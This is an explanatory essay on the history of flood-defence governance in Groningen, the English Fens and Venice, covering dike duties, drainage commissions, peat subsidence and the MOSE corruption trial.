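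Farmers also lost influence over the dikes they maintained. Water management posts had once rotated among the long-established farms, but a rural gentry gradually took over the posts. In the eighteenth century, a post supervising drainage brought its holder 150 to 200 florins a year, plus fines.

Most tenants in the area held hereditary leases at a fixed rent. Soens argues that this gave landowners no incentive to help with the sea dikes. Suppose a farm earned 300 guilders a year before rent, and the rent was fixed at 200. If earnings rose to 400, the tenant's income would double from 100 to 200, but the owner would still receive 200. If earnings fell to 200, the tenant would have nothing left for himself or the dike. The owner had little reason to pay for improvements unless he feared the tenant would go bankrupt.

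The labour duty is a clear case of drift. It had relied on farmers who owned their land, could afford repairs and had a say in how the dikes were run, but by 1700 it fell on tenants who often had none of these advantages.

### The floods of 1686 and 1717

The St Martin's flood of 1686 killed about 1,900 people, some 1,600 of them in the province of Groningen. A report the next year described the dikes as precarious. Thirty years later the dikes were still weak, and Thomas van Seeratt, a Swedish seaman who later improved them, warned that they would break. The Christmas flood of 1717 killed around 2,300 people and 35,000 animals in the province. Along the whole North Sea coast it killed between 11,399 and 13,352 people, more than any other flood in the region's history.

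The best evidence on who died comes from Uithuizermeeden, a coastal parish in Hunsingo that lost 313 people to flooding in 1686 and 209 in 1717. Soens estimates that about a third of the inhabitants died in the first flood and a fifth in the second. He matched a list of the damage in 1717, household by household, with a land tax register from 1721.

| Households in 1717, by farm size in 1721 | Number of households | Deaths | Cattle lost |
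| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3.7 hectares | 13 | 2 | 18 |
| 3.7 to 14.6 hectares | 17 | 27 | 86 |
| 14.6 to 25.1 hectares | 27 | 11 | 162 |
| Over 25.1 hectares | 29 | 6 | 290 |
| No longer in the register | 88 | 163 | 169 |

The 88 households that had disappeared by 1721 suffered 78% of the deaths. They lost fewer than two cattle each, compared with ten each on the largest farms, so most were probably poor. Labourers often lived on low ground or right beside the sea dike, in weaker houses than those of the large farmers. Many of the people most likely to drown therefore had no land and no part in decisions about the dikes.

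These deaths also complicate the study's measure of severity, because a higher death toll in 1717 than in 1570 does not by itself prove that upkeep had become worse. Soens notes that the number of labourers and cottagers on the Wadden Sea coast had been growing since the sixteenth century. Investors had also enclosed salt marshes that used to protect the old dikes from the waves. The same surge through the same gap would therefore have killed more people in 1717 than in 1570.

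Groningen's weak rules cannot explain the whole disaster, since about four-fifths of the victims died outside the Netherlands. Comparing Groningen with neighbouring Friesland is more helpful. Groninger Archieven's *Literatuuroverzicht* (2018), a reading list on the flood, includes a magazine issue on why Groningen suffered more damage than Friesland. Hereditary leases predominated along this coast, but Friesland was an exception. This fits Soens's argument about landowners' incentives, though the surge may also have hit the two provinces differently.

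### A bill that nobody wanted

After the Christmas flood, a provincial committee declared that each farmer was still responsible for repairing his own stretch of dike, but many could not do it. Between 30% and 35% of holdings on land owned by the province changed tenants from 1717 to 1721. In many parts of the Netherlands, fewer than 2% changed tenants in a normal year.

The money would have had to come from the city of Groningen, whose citizens and institutions owned much of the land, or from the provincial administration, which van Bavel and colleagues identify with the surrounding countryside, the Ommelanden. The two were old rivals. The city had given some help after the flood of 1686, but in 1717 it stopped taking an active role. Each side picked out the customs and precedents that made the other responsible and waited for the other to commit money first. Sundberg (2022) also describes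 city and countryside using the history of earlier floods to shift the cost of reconstruction.

The city could defend its position by pointing to its long exemption, and the countryside could point to the city's growing wealth in land. Neither side could lose the argument as long as it kept waiting, but in the meantime the farmers had to live behind the broken dikes. By this stage the old rules no longer persisted through drift alone, because people who saved money under them were helping to keep them in place.

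Van Tielhof covers the 1717 flood under the heading "a tragedy" in a chapter on cooperation between districts, which suggests a focus on cooperation rather than inequality. The repairs were too expensive for the people responsible for a stretch of dike, and no authority could make a larger area share the cost.

### Tenants who could afford to invest

Van Bavel and colleagues argue that the tenants eventually broke the deadlock. After 1750, the prices of grain and other farm products rose while rents stayed fixed, so the tenants kept the gains. Tenants with large farms became rich enough to take a bigger part in water management, and many later bought their land. They now had the money to invest in dikes and kept the profits that good dikes protected.

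The fixed rent helps to explain both the failure and the recovery. It left poor tenants alone with the duty to maintain the dikes when prices were low, but gave such tenants a strong reason to carry it out when prices were high. Land use became even more unequal during the recovery, but severe floods did not return. In 1825 some dikes broke around the city of Groningen. The flooding killed few people directly, though a malaria outbreak afterwards killed a tenth of the population.

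This doesn't fully explain why severe flooding stopped after 1717, more than thirty years before farm prices made the tenants better off. Van Seeratt probably deserves part of the credit. The works that Groninger Archieven list describe how the first plans to strengthen the dikes failed and how he then changed the way the province managed them. One article calls his approach the beginning of modern dike management. Sundberg also argues in *Floods, Worms, and Cattle Plague* that the disasters of this period led the Dutch to redesign institutions and technology. So better dikes may have come before a secure source of money for their upkeep.

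### Two conclusions and their limits

The study's first conclusion is that dike rules have to change along with the distribution of wealth. Both equal and unequal societies could keep the water out if their rules suited them. Problems arose when inequality rose and the rules stayed the same. Flanders had similar problems after the Black Death, when land use became more equal.

According to van Cruyningen's *From disaster to sustainability* (2014), poor maintenance was the main cause of the great floods in the south-western Netherlands in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Townspeople then became the most important landowners there, as they later did in Groningen, but in the south-west they invested in drainage and obtained state support for polders at risk. Their tenants were also willing to invest in the flood defences. Urban ownership alone therefore does not explain Groningen's neglect.

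The second conclusion is that disaster alone does not bring reform. Groningen is the strongest example, because it kept the old system after 1686 despite 1,600 deaths and a written warning. Soens adds that around 1700 regional authorities used floods as an argument against the labour duty, but that similar reforms also happened in places without floods. The evidence from 1717 is more mixed because of van Seeratt's work. In the south-west, floods also led to change indirectly, by bringing in new owners.

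The study covers only regions where inequality or the dike rules had changed and where good records survived. This selection suits a study of how change happens, but it leaves out places where wealth and rules both stayed the same and the dikes failed anyway. The Gini figures also can't be used to show that one region was more unequal than another, because the Groningen registers cover everyone who farmed land, whether as owner or tenant, while the Guelders figures mostly cover tenants. Both leave out people without any land.

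The study also does not fully control for storms. For the rivers, it notes that a reconstruction of the Rhine's flow at Basel since 1268 does not match the floods downstream. But Basel is hundreds of kilometres from Guelders, and measurements there miss downstream tributaries and any ice jams.

Chance could more easily explain the timing of the floods in Groningen than in Guelders. If the fifteen Guelders floods between 1440 and 1560 had been scattered at random, the probability of ten or more falling in the last forty years would be less than 1%. Groningen had only two severe floods in three centuries, and the probability of both falling between 1635 and 1725 by chance is about 9%. Both figures are probably too low, because floods tend to cluster and the boundaries between periods were chosen with the flood dates already known.

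## English drainage commissions, 1427–1930

In Guelders and Groningen, dike rules stayed in force long after the society they suited had gone, but under English law a drainage commission's authority ran out after a few years unless the crown renewed it. The crown appointed these "commissions of sewers" ("sewer" then meant any watercourse) to inspect drains and sea walls and charge landowners for repairs. In 1663, Parliament replaced the commissions in the Fens, an area of peat and silt in eastern England, with a permanent body, the Bedford Level Corporation. The Corporation lasted 257 years, but it had lost most of its territory long before it closed.

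### Juries, orders and rates

The crown began appointing these commissions in the thirteenth century, usually after landowners had petitioned it about a flood or a weak bank. Most commissioners were local landowners. In 1339 Edward III heard that the banks and ditches around Wisbech, in the Fens, were broken. He sent commissioners to find out whose neglect was to blame and who held land that the banks protected, and to make those people do repairs in proportion to their land. The order appears in Victoria County History's *The Middle Level of the Fens and its reclamation* (1936).

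The commissioners summoned a jury of local men, who reported what was broken and who was responsible. They then ordered those people to do the work and could seize their goods if they refused. The duty to repair old banks and ditches usually went with the land, as the Dutch labour duty did. The commissioners charged a rate for new works. In 1340 they levied twopence an acre around Elm and the south side of Wisbech to block a harmful stream and build a causeway.

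Juries were willing to accuse powerful people. In 1438 one jury reported the abbots of Thorney and Crowland, the bishop of Ely, a knight and the towns of Wisbech and Elm, among others. A year later a jury complained that the whole of Wisbech Fen was under water because of neglect along a watercourse called the South Ea. The abbot of Thorney and the bishop should have maintained one side of it. Juries reported such neglect repeatedly, and the Victoria County History concludes that the commissioners were ineffective and the fenlanders lacked public spirit.

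That verdict is a little harsh. A jury's job was to report defects, so its records list the broken banks but not the sound ones. Victoria County History also explains that winter floods enriched the meadows, which were among the most valuable land in the Fens. An abbot with a lot of meadow could sensibly accept some flooding that would ruin a neighbour's crops.

Commissioners often had a conflict of interest because they owned land in the area they were judging. *The Anti-projector, or, The history of the Fen project*, a seventeenth-century pamphlet against draining the Fens, accuses an earlier promoter of packing a commission with men who were both judges and parties, so that he could drain his own land at public expense. The pamphlet is too biased to establish what the promoter did, but the system allowed such abuse.

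### When a commission ran out

The act of 1427 gave commissions of sewers a statutory basis. It mostly wrote existing practice into law, and its purpose may have been to spread the methods of Romney Marsh in Kent, where local officials supervised the sea defences continuously. The act expired after ten years, in October 1437, but the work continued: the jury that accused the bishop of Ely sat the following year. The crown had been appointing commissions for well over a century before the act and could still do so after it lapsed.

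The Statute of Sewers of 1531 became the lasting foundation of English drainage law, and an act of 1708 left its main powers in place. Each commission still had a limited term of three years at first, five from 1549 and ten from 1571. A short term gave the crown a regular chance to drop idle or corrupt commissioners. But under the 1531 statute, a commission's rules lapsed with it unless the king had approved them.

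Parliament dealt with this in 1571 by letting written and sealed rules outlive the commission that made them. When a ten-year term ended, justices of the peace could enforce the rules for up to a year while the area waited for new commissioners. Commissioners still had to seek renewal, but a landowner could no longer escape a repair order simply by waiting for their term to end.

Debts were harder to carry over, as in the Fens after the English Civil War. A company of investors had finished draining the area under an act of 1649, taxing its members and selling the land of those who did not pay. That act lost its legal force when the monarchy returned in 1660. Parliament passed two stopgap acts to keep up the maintenance, but by 1663 about £4,000 in taxes and penalties was unpaid, and people who had lost their land wanted it back.

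The *Bedford Level Act 1663* gave these disputes to a special court of senior judges, who decided who owed the £4,000 and how much to compensate either side for money spent on the works. Old rents could be collected as if the 1649 act had been valid. The drains had kept working without interruption during the disputes.

### What the courts allowed

The 1531 statute let commissioners charge only those who benefited directly from the works or whose land the works saved from damage. The courts used this rule to protect landowners from unfair bills. In Rooke's Case (1598), commissioners had charged the whole cost of repairing a bank of the Thames to the owner of the adjoining land. The court held that everyone whose land was at risk had to share the cost.

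The benefit rule also exempted owners of farms on higher ground. Rainwater from their land ran down into the Fens and filled the drains, but they paid nothing towards the drains because they didn't benefit from them.

The courts were also wary of new works. In the Case of the Isle of Ely (1609), the judges held that commissioners could not use their ordinary powers to cut a new river or charge whole towns for one. This was a reasonable safeguard against schemes like the one in *The Anti-projector*. But repairing the old channels was no longer enough in the Fens. Silt had blocked the rivers' outlet at Wisbech in the Middle Ages, and much of the water now reached the sea at King's Lynn, by a route up to 50 miles longer. On such flat land, the extra distance made floods more likely.

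### A corporation of investors

Private investors paid for the new channels. In 1630 the Earl of Bedford agreed with the commissioners of sewers to drain the southern Fens in return for 95,000 acres of the land. He and thirteen partners divided the venture into 20 shares. Each share cost at least £500 and committed its holder to a twentieth of all expenses. According to *Management 1630*, a local history on ousewashes.info, expenses had reached £93,000 by March 1637, or £4,650 a share. This first company could not tax its members or force them to pay, and many went bankrupt.

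The 1663 act turned the investors into a corporation with "Succession for ever", because the works would not survive without "a perpetuall constant Care". The Corporation became the permanent commission of sewers for the area, and Parliament barred all other commissioners from interfering. The Corporation could build new works if it compensated the owners of any land it cut through. A single jury could now deal with the whole area, whereas earlier commissioners had needed a separate jury for each of six counties.

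Control depended on owning part of the 95,000 acres. The governor and six bailiffs each needed at least 400 acres, and the twenty conservators, who made up the rest of the board, each needed 200. An owner needed 100 acres to vote in the yearly elections, so there could never be more than 950 voters, and far fewer took part. In 1805 William Saffery won the post of register, the Corporation's chief legal officer, by 82 votes to 81.

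Yearly elections produced little turnover at the top. Successive Dukes of Bedford served as governor, including one who took over at age three in 1711 and another at age five in 1771. Until 1809, the board held its elections in London, about seventy miles from the land it drained.

Checks on the accounts weakened too. In 1736 the Corporation abolished the separate post of auditor and gave the job to the register. It briefly restored the post in the 1740s, but from 1752 to 1824 the register again did both jobs. Although a different officer received and paid out the money, the register was checking the books of the board whose decisions he carried out.

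At least at first, people outside the Corporation could complain to independent commissioners. According to the National Archives' *Decrees of the Commission for Complaints Against the Bedford Level Corporation*, the commissioners heard from people whose land had become wetter because of drainage elsewhere. They could order the Corporation to pay compensation, and could seize the holdings of investors who ignored them. Their decrees run from 1664 to 1685. In *The Case Of the Owners of more than Sixty Thousand Acres*, landowners just outside the drained area protested that the Corporation's dam and sluice on the Ouse had made the riverbed silt up, leaving their own drains with nowhere to empty.

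### Taxes on a third of the land

The Corporation maintained drainage works across 307,000 acres, but its general tax fell only on the investors' 95,000. The owners of the other two-thirds had in effect contributed in advance by giving up the land the investors received. This exchange was fair as long as the tax on the 95,000 acres could cover upkeep. The Corporation could also tax other land for special works, but only where the owners benefited directly.

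The Corporation had strong powers on paper to collect the tax. It could add a penalty of up to a third of the tax, and after four months of arrears it could sell enough of the debtor's land to cover the debt. The act required a public notice of the sale in Ely and let tenants harvest their crops. These rules were much gentler than the Flemish "right of abandon", under which a small owner could lose everything to the people running the repairs.

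Even so, landowners were constantly behind on their payments. Selling land for unpaid tax works only if someone is willing to buy it and take on the future taxes, which was probably least likely where drainage was worst. From 1667 the tax varied with the quality of the soil, starting at fourpence an acre for the poorest and rising through eleven grades. That system lasted until 1862 in the central Fens. By then much of the land had sunk, and its quality may have changed a good deal.

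The Bedford Level Corporation borrowed to cover the gap. Its receiver's accounts for 1763–64, *The account of John Waddington, Esq*, list taxes, land sales and loans as receipts. The *Middle Level Act 1862* refers to two earlier "Bond Acts" for the Corporation, dated 1755 and 1772. Interest on the debt then took money that could have paid for repairs.

Victoria County History attributes the board's failure to carry out essential maintenance to arrears and factions among its members. Denver Sluice, which controlled the flow between the Ouse and the southern Fens, shows how long a decision could take. A high tide and floods wrecked it in 1713, and the land behind it was at times almost a lake, but the Corporation did not rebuild it until 1748–50. The delay was partly due to lack of money, but the merchants of King's Lynn had also always hated the sluice, and engineers disagreed about whether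 it did more harm than good.

### Drained peat sinks

For about forty years the new drains worked fairly well, and farmers grew crops on land that nobody had ever ploughed. But peat shrinks as it dries, and it decays once air reaches it. Within a few decades many of the main channels were flowing higher than the fields beside them, between banks of the same light, crumbling soil. Water could no longer run off the fields by gravity, and the banks were under more strain.

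Better drainage made this worse by exposing more peat to the air. In *Imperial Mud*, the historian Boyce calls this the fundamental paradox of the Fens, because an efficient drainage scheme enlarged the problem it was meant to solve. Victoria County History says that neither Cornelius Vermuyden, the Dutch engineer who designed the main works, nor any of his colleagues foresaw the effect. Rijnland's bogs had been sinking for centuries by then, but that experience does not seem to have informed the plans for the Fens.

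By the 1840s at least one landowner expected drained peat to sink. William Wells led a group that was about to drain Whittlesey Mere, a large lake south-east of Peterborough. According to Great Fen, a wetland restoration project in the area, his engineer set a timber post in the clay beneath the peat in 1848, so that it would stay still while the ground sank. An iron column replaced it in 1851, its top level with the ground. UKCEH (2022), a British environmental research centre, reports that the top of the column, known as the Holme Post, is now 4 metres above the surface. The site is 3 metres below sea level and is the lowest point in Britain.

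*Holme Fen*, a local history page from Capturing Cambridge, gives an earlier reading from 1955. Weightman's *Peat loss in my lifetime* adds estimates for modern farmland.

| Place and period | Ground lost | Average loss per year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holme Post, 1851–1955 | 12 feet (3.7 m) | 3.5 cm | Capturing Cambridge |
| Holme Post, 1851–2022 | 4 m | 2.3 cm | UKCEH |
| Fen peat on average, reported in 1934 | No total given | 1.3 cm | Victoria County History |
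| Worst places in the Fens, about 1884–1934 | 6 feet (1.8 m) | 3.7 cm | Victoria County History |
| Intensively farmed peat, estimates from 2009 and 2011 | No total given | 2.1 cm | Weightman |
| Some fields near the Holme Post, over nearly 60 years | 6 feet (1.8 m) | 3 cm | A farmer's estimate, in Weightman |

The post gives the best of these measurements because it has a fixed base, but it stands at one unusually deep and wet spot. Natural England (2024), the government's conservation adviser, says the bog there was about 6 metres thick before drainage. Most of the sinking at the post happened before 1955. The two readings, both rounded, imply a loss of only about half a centimetre a year since then. The site is now a nature reserve, and much of the peat that could shrink has already gone. Farmland elsewhere is probably still sinking faster. Dry peat can also burn, and a fire at Holme Fen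 during the drought of summer 2026 lasted several months.

Fen farmers responded by pumping. In 1748 a local writer, Thomas Neale, reported 250 windmills in the district between the Nene and the Ouse, lifting water from the fields into the drains. Each mill helped its owner, but a great many of them emptied onto the parish of Manea, where Neale said the number of sheep had fallen from two or three thousand to about three hundred. He proposed that Manea get mills of its own.

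Steam pumps were much stronger than windmills, but they too had to lift water higher as the ground sank. The pump that drained Whittlesey Mere in 1851 could lift 101 tons of water a minute when the drain was 2 or 3 feet above the water in the field, but only 74.5 tons when it was 5 feet above. Another 2 or 3 feet of sinking therefore reduced the pump's capacity by about a quarter, even if the owners kept it in perfect order. They could run it for longer or buy a bigger one, but either would dry out more peat.

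Costs were rising because of the peat, and also because tides were filling the river mouths with silt. The Corporation and its critics spent much of the eighteenth century arguing about how to clear them. One remedy, a straight channel called the Eau Brink Cut, opened in 1821, seventy years after it was proposed. It helped, though less than people had hoped. The Victoria County History argues that these disputes distracted everyone from the sinking land. But a clear outlet would still have made the shrinking fen easier to drain, so the engineers' work was useful.

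The mistake in draining the Fens was to pay for the works as if their upkeep would cost much the same every year. The drainage itself was not necessarily a mistake, since wheat was growing on the bed of Whittlesey Mere by 1853.

### The districts break away

Pumping led people to organise drainage over smaller areas. A pump served one small area, and the farmers there wanted to decide how much to spend on it. The Corporation at first ordered some mills taken down because the water they pumped endangered the banks. By 1726 the drains were so bad that it could no longer oppose the mills, and the following year Parliament let landowners at Haddenham set up a pump and tax themselves for it. Dozens of similar districts followed over the next 150 years.

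These districts were open to smaller landowners than the Corporation was. The 1757 *Bedford Level* act, which covered fens around Soham and Isleham, required a commissioner to hold at least 30 acres. Large owners kept an advantage, because a commissioner could have an extra agent on the board for every 200 acres he held above that minimum.

Larger parts of the Corporation also broke away. Vermuyden had divided its territory into North, Middle and South Levels, and from 1697 each raised its own taxes and ran its own internal works under the board's general control. The North Level took over most of its affairs in 1753. In 1810 an act put the Middle Level's main waterways under commissioners who all owned land there, and in 1862 the Middle Level left altogether. The present-day Middle Level Commissioners, its successor, say that landowners there had wanted more local works and spending than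 the Corporation was willing or able to provide.

The landowners had some reason to complain. By the nineteenth century the Corporation was drawing a large income from property in the Middle Level but spending very little of it outside the South Level. A bill introduced in 1843 eventually allowed the landowners' commissioners to cut a new outlet, despite the Corporation's opposition. For some years after the outlet opened, the Middle Level had thoroughly adequate drainage, which also supports the landowners' case.

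The break-up made it harder to manage a river as a whole. Boat owners, ports and drainage districts all wanted different water levels, and each had its own authority. For example, under a 1753 rule, nobody could open the Tongs Drain, the Middle Level's emergency outlet, unless a bank had broken or was about to, or the water stood more than a foot above the lowest fields. Even then, ten commissioners had to sign the order, five from each of two groups of interests. By the time they had all signed, the fields would often already be flooded.

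Local boards could also be slow to act. Middle Level landowners spent the years after 1836 arguing over rival engineering schemes. They called in an engineer and settled on a plan only after a flood covered almost the whole district in the winter of 1841–42. The Corporation kept the remaining works in the South Level until 1920, when a new drainage board for the Ouse took them over.

### One authority for each river

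By the 1920s England and Wales had 361 drainage authorities. Boards and residents complained to the Ministry of Agriculture that many of these bodies had legal powers but too little money to use them. In March 1927 the government appointed a royal commission under Lord Bledisloe, which reported that December. The commission called the existing law "vague and ill-defined" and "even chaotic", and proposed one board for each main river, with authority over the local boards along it. A House of Lords committee had recommended much the same in 1877.

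The Land Drainage Act 1930 finally created these catchment boards. It also ended the 400-year-old rule that only those who benefited directly had to pay. A catchment board could now charge county councils throughout a river's basin, so the uplands helped pay for draining the water they sent down. In Somerset the new money paid for better routine river upkeep. Improvements there would have cost £5 or £6 an acre, which farmers could not afford during the agricultural depression.

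The act was narrower than the commission's plan, listing 47 river basins where the commission had identified a hundred. By November 1931 catchment boards covered about two-thirds of England and Wales.

Under the new law, Parliament turned the 49 commissions of sewers still at work into drainage boards, so their areas did not have to set up new institutions. The small boards have lasted much better than the large river bodies above them, which have changed several times. River boards replaced the catchment boards after 1948, river authorities replaced the river boards in 1965, and the Environment Agency now looks after the main rivers in England.

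In the Middle Level, the landowners' commissioners still had to deal with the sinking peat. After a serious flood in 1912, people called for pumps at St Germans, where the district's water enters the Ouse, but the commissioners did not decide to build them until 1929. The station opened in 1934, cost about £224,000 and could move 3,000 tons of water a minute. A larger station replaced it in 2011.

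### Internal drainage boards today

The local bodies are now called internal drainage boards. England had 112 of them in 2018, covering 1.2 million hectares, or nearly a tenth of the country. About half of that land depends on pumps. The smallest board covered 181 hectares and the largest almost 53,000. The Dutch merged most of their small boards in the twentieth century, but many English ones have stayed separate and share staff instead.

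A board gets its local income from farmers, who pay it a drainage rate directly, and from everyone else through the local council. The board charges the council a special levy, which the council covers from council tax and other income. In a small case of drift, the boards still divide the farmers' charge according to what each holding would have rented for in April 1988.

Councils that pay the levy appoint members to the board, but at most one more than the farmers and other ratepayers elect. A council that pays most of the bill can therefore end up with only a bare majority, which is less say than its share of the cost would suggest. The limit protects farmers, who know the drains and would lose their crops, from being outvoted by towns.

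The levy has become politically contentious. A board decides how much it needs, and the council has to pay it. But councils in England cannot raise council tax beyond a yearly limit without holding a referendum, so when the levy grows faster than that limit allows, they have to cut other services or use reserves. The levy also depends on energy prices, because boards use energy to pump water.

South Holland District Council, in the Lincolnshire Fens, set up a campaign group for councils with drainage boards in their areas. Rush (2026), in *Drainage group marks three years*, reports that 41 authorities had joined by October 2026. The national government provides some money, including a payment in the same district that Purser-Ward (2026) describes in *£2.6 million government investment strengthens South Holland’s drainage infrastructure*. Such a payment can renew pumps and banks, but the board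 still has to raise money every year to run them.

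## Venice's water authority, 1501–2014

Landowners ran most of the Flemish and English boards, but in Venice the state managed the water. The lagoon, which lies behind a chain of narrow, sandy islands, was the city's harbour and its best defence. In 1501 the Council of Ten, one of the Republic's highest governing bodies, created a board of three *savi alle acque* ("wise men for the waters") to maintain the lagoon, and this board was the beginning of the Magistrato alle Acque, or water magistracy. The Italian government abolished an office of that name in June 2014, less than three weeks after police arrested two of its former heads in a corruption case over the city's new flood barriers.

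### Nobles, engineers and fishermen

The three savi carried out policy, and from 1505 a larger council, the *collegio delle acque*, took the main decisions. It included the savi, the doge (Venice's head of state) and usually about fifty others, most of them senior politicians. Only nobles could be elected to the magistracy, and they served fixed terms. Venice rotated some of its high offices quickly. The men who prepared the government's agenda, for example, served for six months and then could not hold that office again for another six. Their terms were staggered, so they never all left together.

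The engineers, called *proti*, came from the class of citizens below the nobility and held their posts for life. From 1542 a public mathematician also advised the magistracy, and the collegio consulted eight experienced fishermen from the lagoon's fishing guilds. A newly elected noble could therefore turn to people who already knew the channels and worked for the state. The magistracy also had its own income from a 5% inheritance tax, which it collected itself.

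The water authority's job was to stop the lagoon from silting up, keep the inlets open to ships, protect the sandbars and control the rivers that ran into the lagoon. Private building came under public control wherever it might upset the balance between land and water.

On river matters, the magistracy could overrule even the office that Venice created in 1556 to promote farming on the mainland. It blocked irrigation schemes, and its own works exposed land near the Sile, Brenta and Piave to frequent floods. The diversion of the Sile in 1683 created marshes that lasted more than two centuries. In 1777 communities in the area, under pressure from landowners, drew up a protest that included doctors' reports on the peasants' health. None of these people had a vote in the magistracy, which protected the lagoon partly by moving the damage to the mainland.

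The Republic's last major work was the *murazzi*, stone sea walls along the thin island of Pellestrina that are still in use. In the flood of November 1966, the water rose to a record 194 cm and left thousands of people homeless. The flood might have been worse without the walls, but a blog post, Garden in Venice's *Bassa Marea* (2015), overstates their effect when it credits them with saving Venice.

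### Two institutions with one name

The magistracy ended when the Republic fell in 1797, though Scussel (2015), in *I dati idrologici prodotti da ARPAV*, dates its formal suppression under Napoleon to 1808. Some of its rules survived. In 1841 the region's Austrian-run government issued lagoon regulations modelled on the Republic's, and an Italian law of 1963 repeated about ten of the 1841 articles, according to *Revisione della Legge Speciale per Venezia* (Baldin, Baruffi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the city's special laws for the Venice order of engineers.

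Italy revived the office after severe floods in the Veneto in May 1905. According to water70percent's *On the ancient Venecian Hydrography* (2010), the prime minister, Alessandro Fortis, called for a single authority over the region's water that year. The Senate debated the bill in March 1907 (Senato del Regno, *Tornata del 13 marzo 1907*, 1907), and it became law on 5 May.

The new Magistrato covered the Veneto and the province of Mantua, a larger territory than the savi had, but it had less standing. It was a branch of the public works ministry in Rome, whereas the savi had belonged to a government that sat in Venice and depended on the lagoon. The 1963 law put the Magistrato in charge of the lagoon and banned new dams and landfill there. Decrees of 1998 moved some of its wider powers elsewhere. In 2014, Artnet News described it as a minor department of the ministry.

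The Magistrato was 107 years old when the government abolished it, and it had been founded 110 years after the fall of the Republic. *MOSE*, a post on the Venice resident's blog I Am Not Making This Up, nevertheless lamented the loss of an agency "with 500 years of history". Because the office was so much younger than that, its failure is weak evidence of how the savi would have coped with a modern construction project.

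### A single builder for the lagoon

After the 1966 flood, a 1973 law declared the protection of Venice a matter of national interest and made the state responsible for controlling high water in the lagoon. It also required the public works minister to appoint a scientific committee to study how to defend the city. A 1984 law abolished that committee and let the ministry bypass the usual rules to negotiate privately with a company or consortium that would carry out the main works. Baldin and colleagues note that the 1984 law described the controls on this builder only in general terms.

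The builder was the Consorzio Venezia Nuova, a consortium of companies. The 1984 law had made its position possible, and a 1991 law put into effect a single concession for all the state's lagoon works. In 1992 the consortium drafted the plan for restoring the lagoon's marshes and channels, which the Magistrato approved the following year. The consortium was now studying what the lagoon needed, proposing the works and building them, so it had a reason to find that more building was necessary. The Magistrato also had no second builder whose prices or designs it could compare, much as an AI tester may have only the developer's account of how a model works.

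Parliament tried to set limits with a 1992 law that reserved at least a quarter of the money for repairing the lagoon's natural features and let the barriers go ahead only if the other works were making adequate progress. In 1995 Parliament repealed the clause that had allowed the private negotiation, but the consortium already had its concession, and it was still the sole contractor for the lagoon works in 2022.

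The largest of these works was MOSE, a system of 78 gates at the lagoon's three inlets. The gates rest underwater and rise to block high tides. Construction began only in 2004, after long disputes over the design, funding and environmental impact, according to The Peninsula's *Venice mayor arrested in graft case* (2014). By June 2014 the project was years late. ANSA's *Venice mayor arrested in flood-system graft scandal* (2014) put the cost at €5.5 billion and the completion date at 2016, while Artnet News put the cost at €7 billion. The gates first protected the city in October 2020.

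The Magistrato had the power to stop the works at any time if the consortium broke environmental or other standards. The day after the arrests, l'Unità (2014) wrote that the Magistrato had merely administered the consortium's choices, often against the wishes of the public and the city council. This was one journalist's judgement, made during a scandal, but a court later came to a similar view.

### The arrests and the verdicts

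The investigation began in 2009 with a routine tax check on a company in Chioggia, at the southern end of the lagoon. Martin (2018), in *La sentenza Mose*, a legal commentary on the main trial, describes how the money moved. Companies working on MOSE issued invoices for consultancy and for building work that was overpriced or did not exist. The state paid the consortium for the invoiced work. A shell company in San Marino then helped turn part of the payment into cash, which went back to the Veneto for bribes. Martin points out that the supply of money was practically unlimited because the public was paying, whereas a briber normally spends his own money and has to stop when it runs out.

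On 4 June 2014 prosecutors announced 25 warrants for jail and ten for house arrest, and placed the mayor of Venice, Giorgio Orsoni, under house arrest. According to DW's *Venice mayor arrested* (2014), authorities said that €25 million had gone abroad to bribe politicians. VareseNews (2014) reported that those arrested also included two former heads of the Magistrato, Maria Giovanna Piva and Patrizio Cuccioletta, and that magistrates ordered the seizure of €40 million in assets from the suspects.

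Prosecutors alleged that the consortium had paid both heads a second salary. According to Blitz Quotidiano, they accused Piva of taking €400,000 a year from 2001 to 2008 to hold back checks that might slow the work, and Cuccioletta, who held the post from 2008 to 2011, of taking the same amount each year plus €500,000 when he left, paid into a Swiss account. The finance police also listed officials' relatives who had found jobs with companies linked to the consortium. Blitz Quotidiano gives Cuccioletta's daughter as an example, though a job for a relative is not in itself proof of a bribe.

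Most of those under investigation took plea deals. Eight people chose a full trial, and the Venice court gave its verdict in September 2017. According to Martin's account of the court's reasoning, the court held that Magistrato officials had put their office at the service of the companies they were supposed to supervise. The consortium's side wrote official documents about its own work that the Magistrato should have written, and could get people it liked into senior supervisory posts.

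The court did not convict the officials, however. It found two of them criminally responsible in its reasoning but closed their cases because the time limit for prosecution had passed. Martin does not name them, but one had held office from 2001 to 2008, which matches Piva's term. That official's time limit had run out in March 2017, six months before the verdict. The court also acquitted one official over a job received after leaving office, which prosecutors had called part of the payment.

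Other defendants had mixed results:

| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A former government minister and a businessman | Corruption: the minister favoured the consortium in return for money | Four years in prison each at first instance; one of them died before the court published its reasons |
| Giorgio Orsoni, mayor of Venice | Illegal campaign funding | Acquitted on declared donations; too late to prosecute on undeclared ones |
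| Emilio Spaziante, retired general of the finance police | Taking money to influence tax checks and criminal cases | Plea deal: four years in prison and confiscation of €500,000 |
| Consorzio Venezia Nuova | Corporate liability | Acquitted in 2025 |

Blitz Quotidiano reported the outcomes for both the mayor and the general. The consortium announced its own acquittal in a statement quoted by Espansione TV (2025). According to the statement, the court found that the consortium had gained nothing from the crimes and blamed only its member companies. This legal point is narrow, since a supervisor can be captured through the firms behind an organisation even if the organisation itself does not profit.

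Bribery clearly contributed to the failure, but it was not the only cause. The single concession made bribery unusually valuable, because anyone who influenced the head of one office could ease checks on almost all of the state's work in the lagoon, and there were no losing bidders to watch for favours. The Magistrato also relied on the consortium's studies well before the years covered by the charges against Piva and Cuccioletta, and even an honest head would have needed his own engineers to challenge those studies.

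### What replaced the Magistrato

The government abolished the Magistrato by a decree of 24 June 2014 and gave its duties to the Provveditorato, the regional office of the same public works ministry. The ministry therefore still supervised the consortium, but through a different office.

The Provveditorato also continued to rely on the consortium's studies. It had the consortium and a research body called CORILA prepare an update to the 1993 lagoon plan, and approved the update in December 2021. National environmental assessors rejected it in June 2022, after turning down earlier versions in 2018 and 2021. Baldin and colleagues conclude that the 1993 plan is probably still in force. The three rejections show the value of a second reviewer, separate from the office that commissioned the plan, with the power to refuse it, though they do not prove that the consortium's work was poor.

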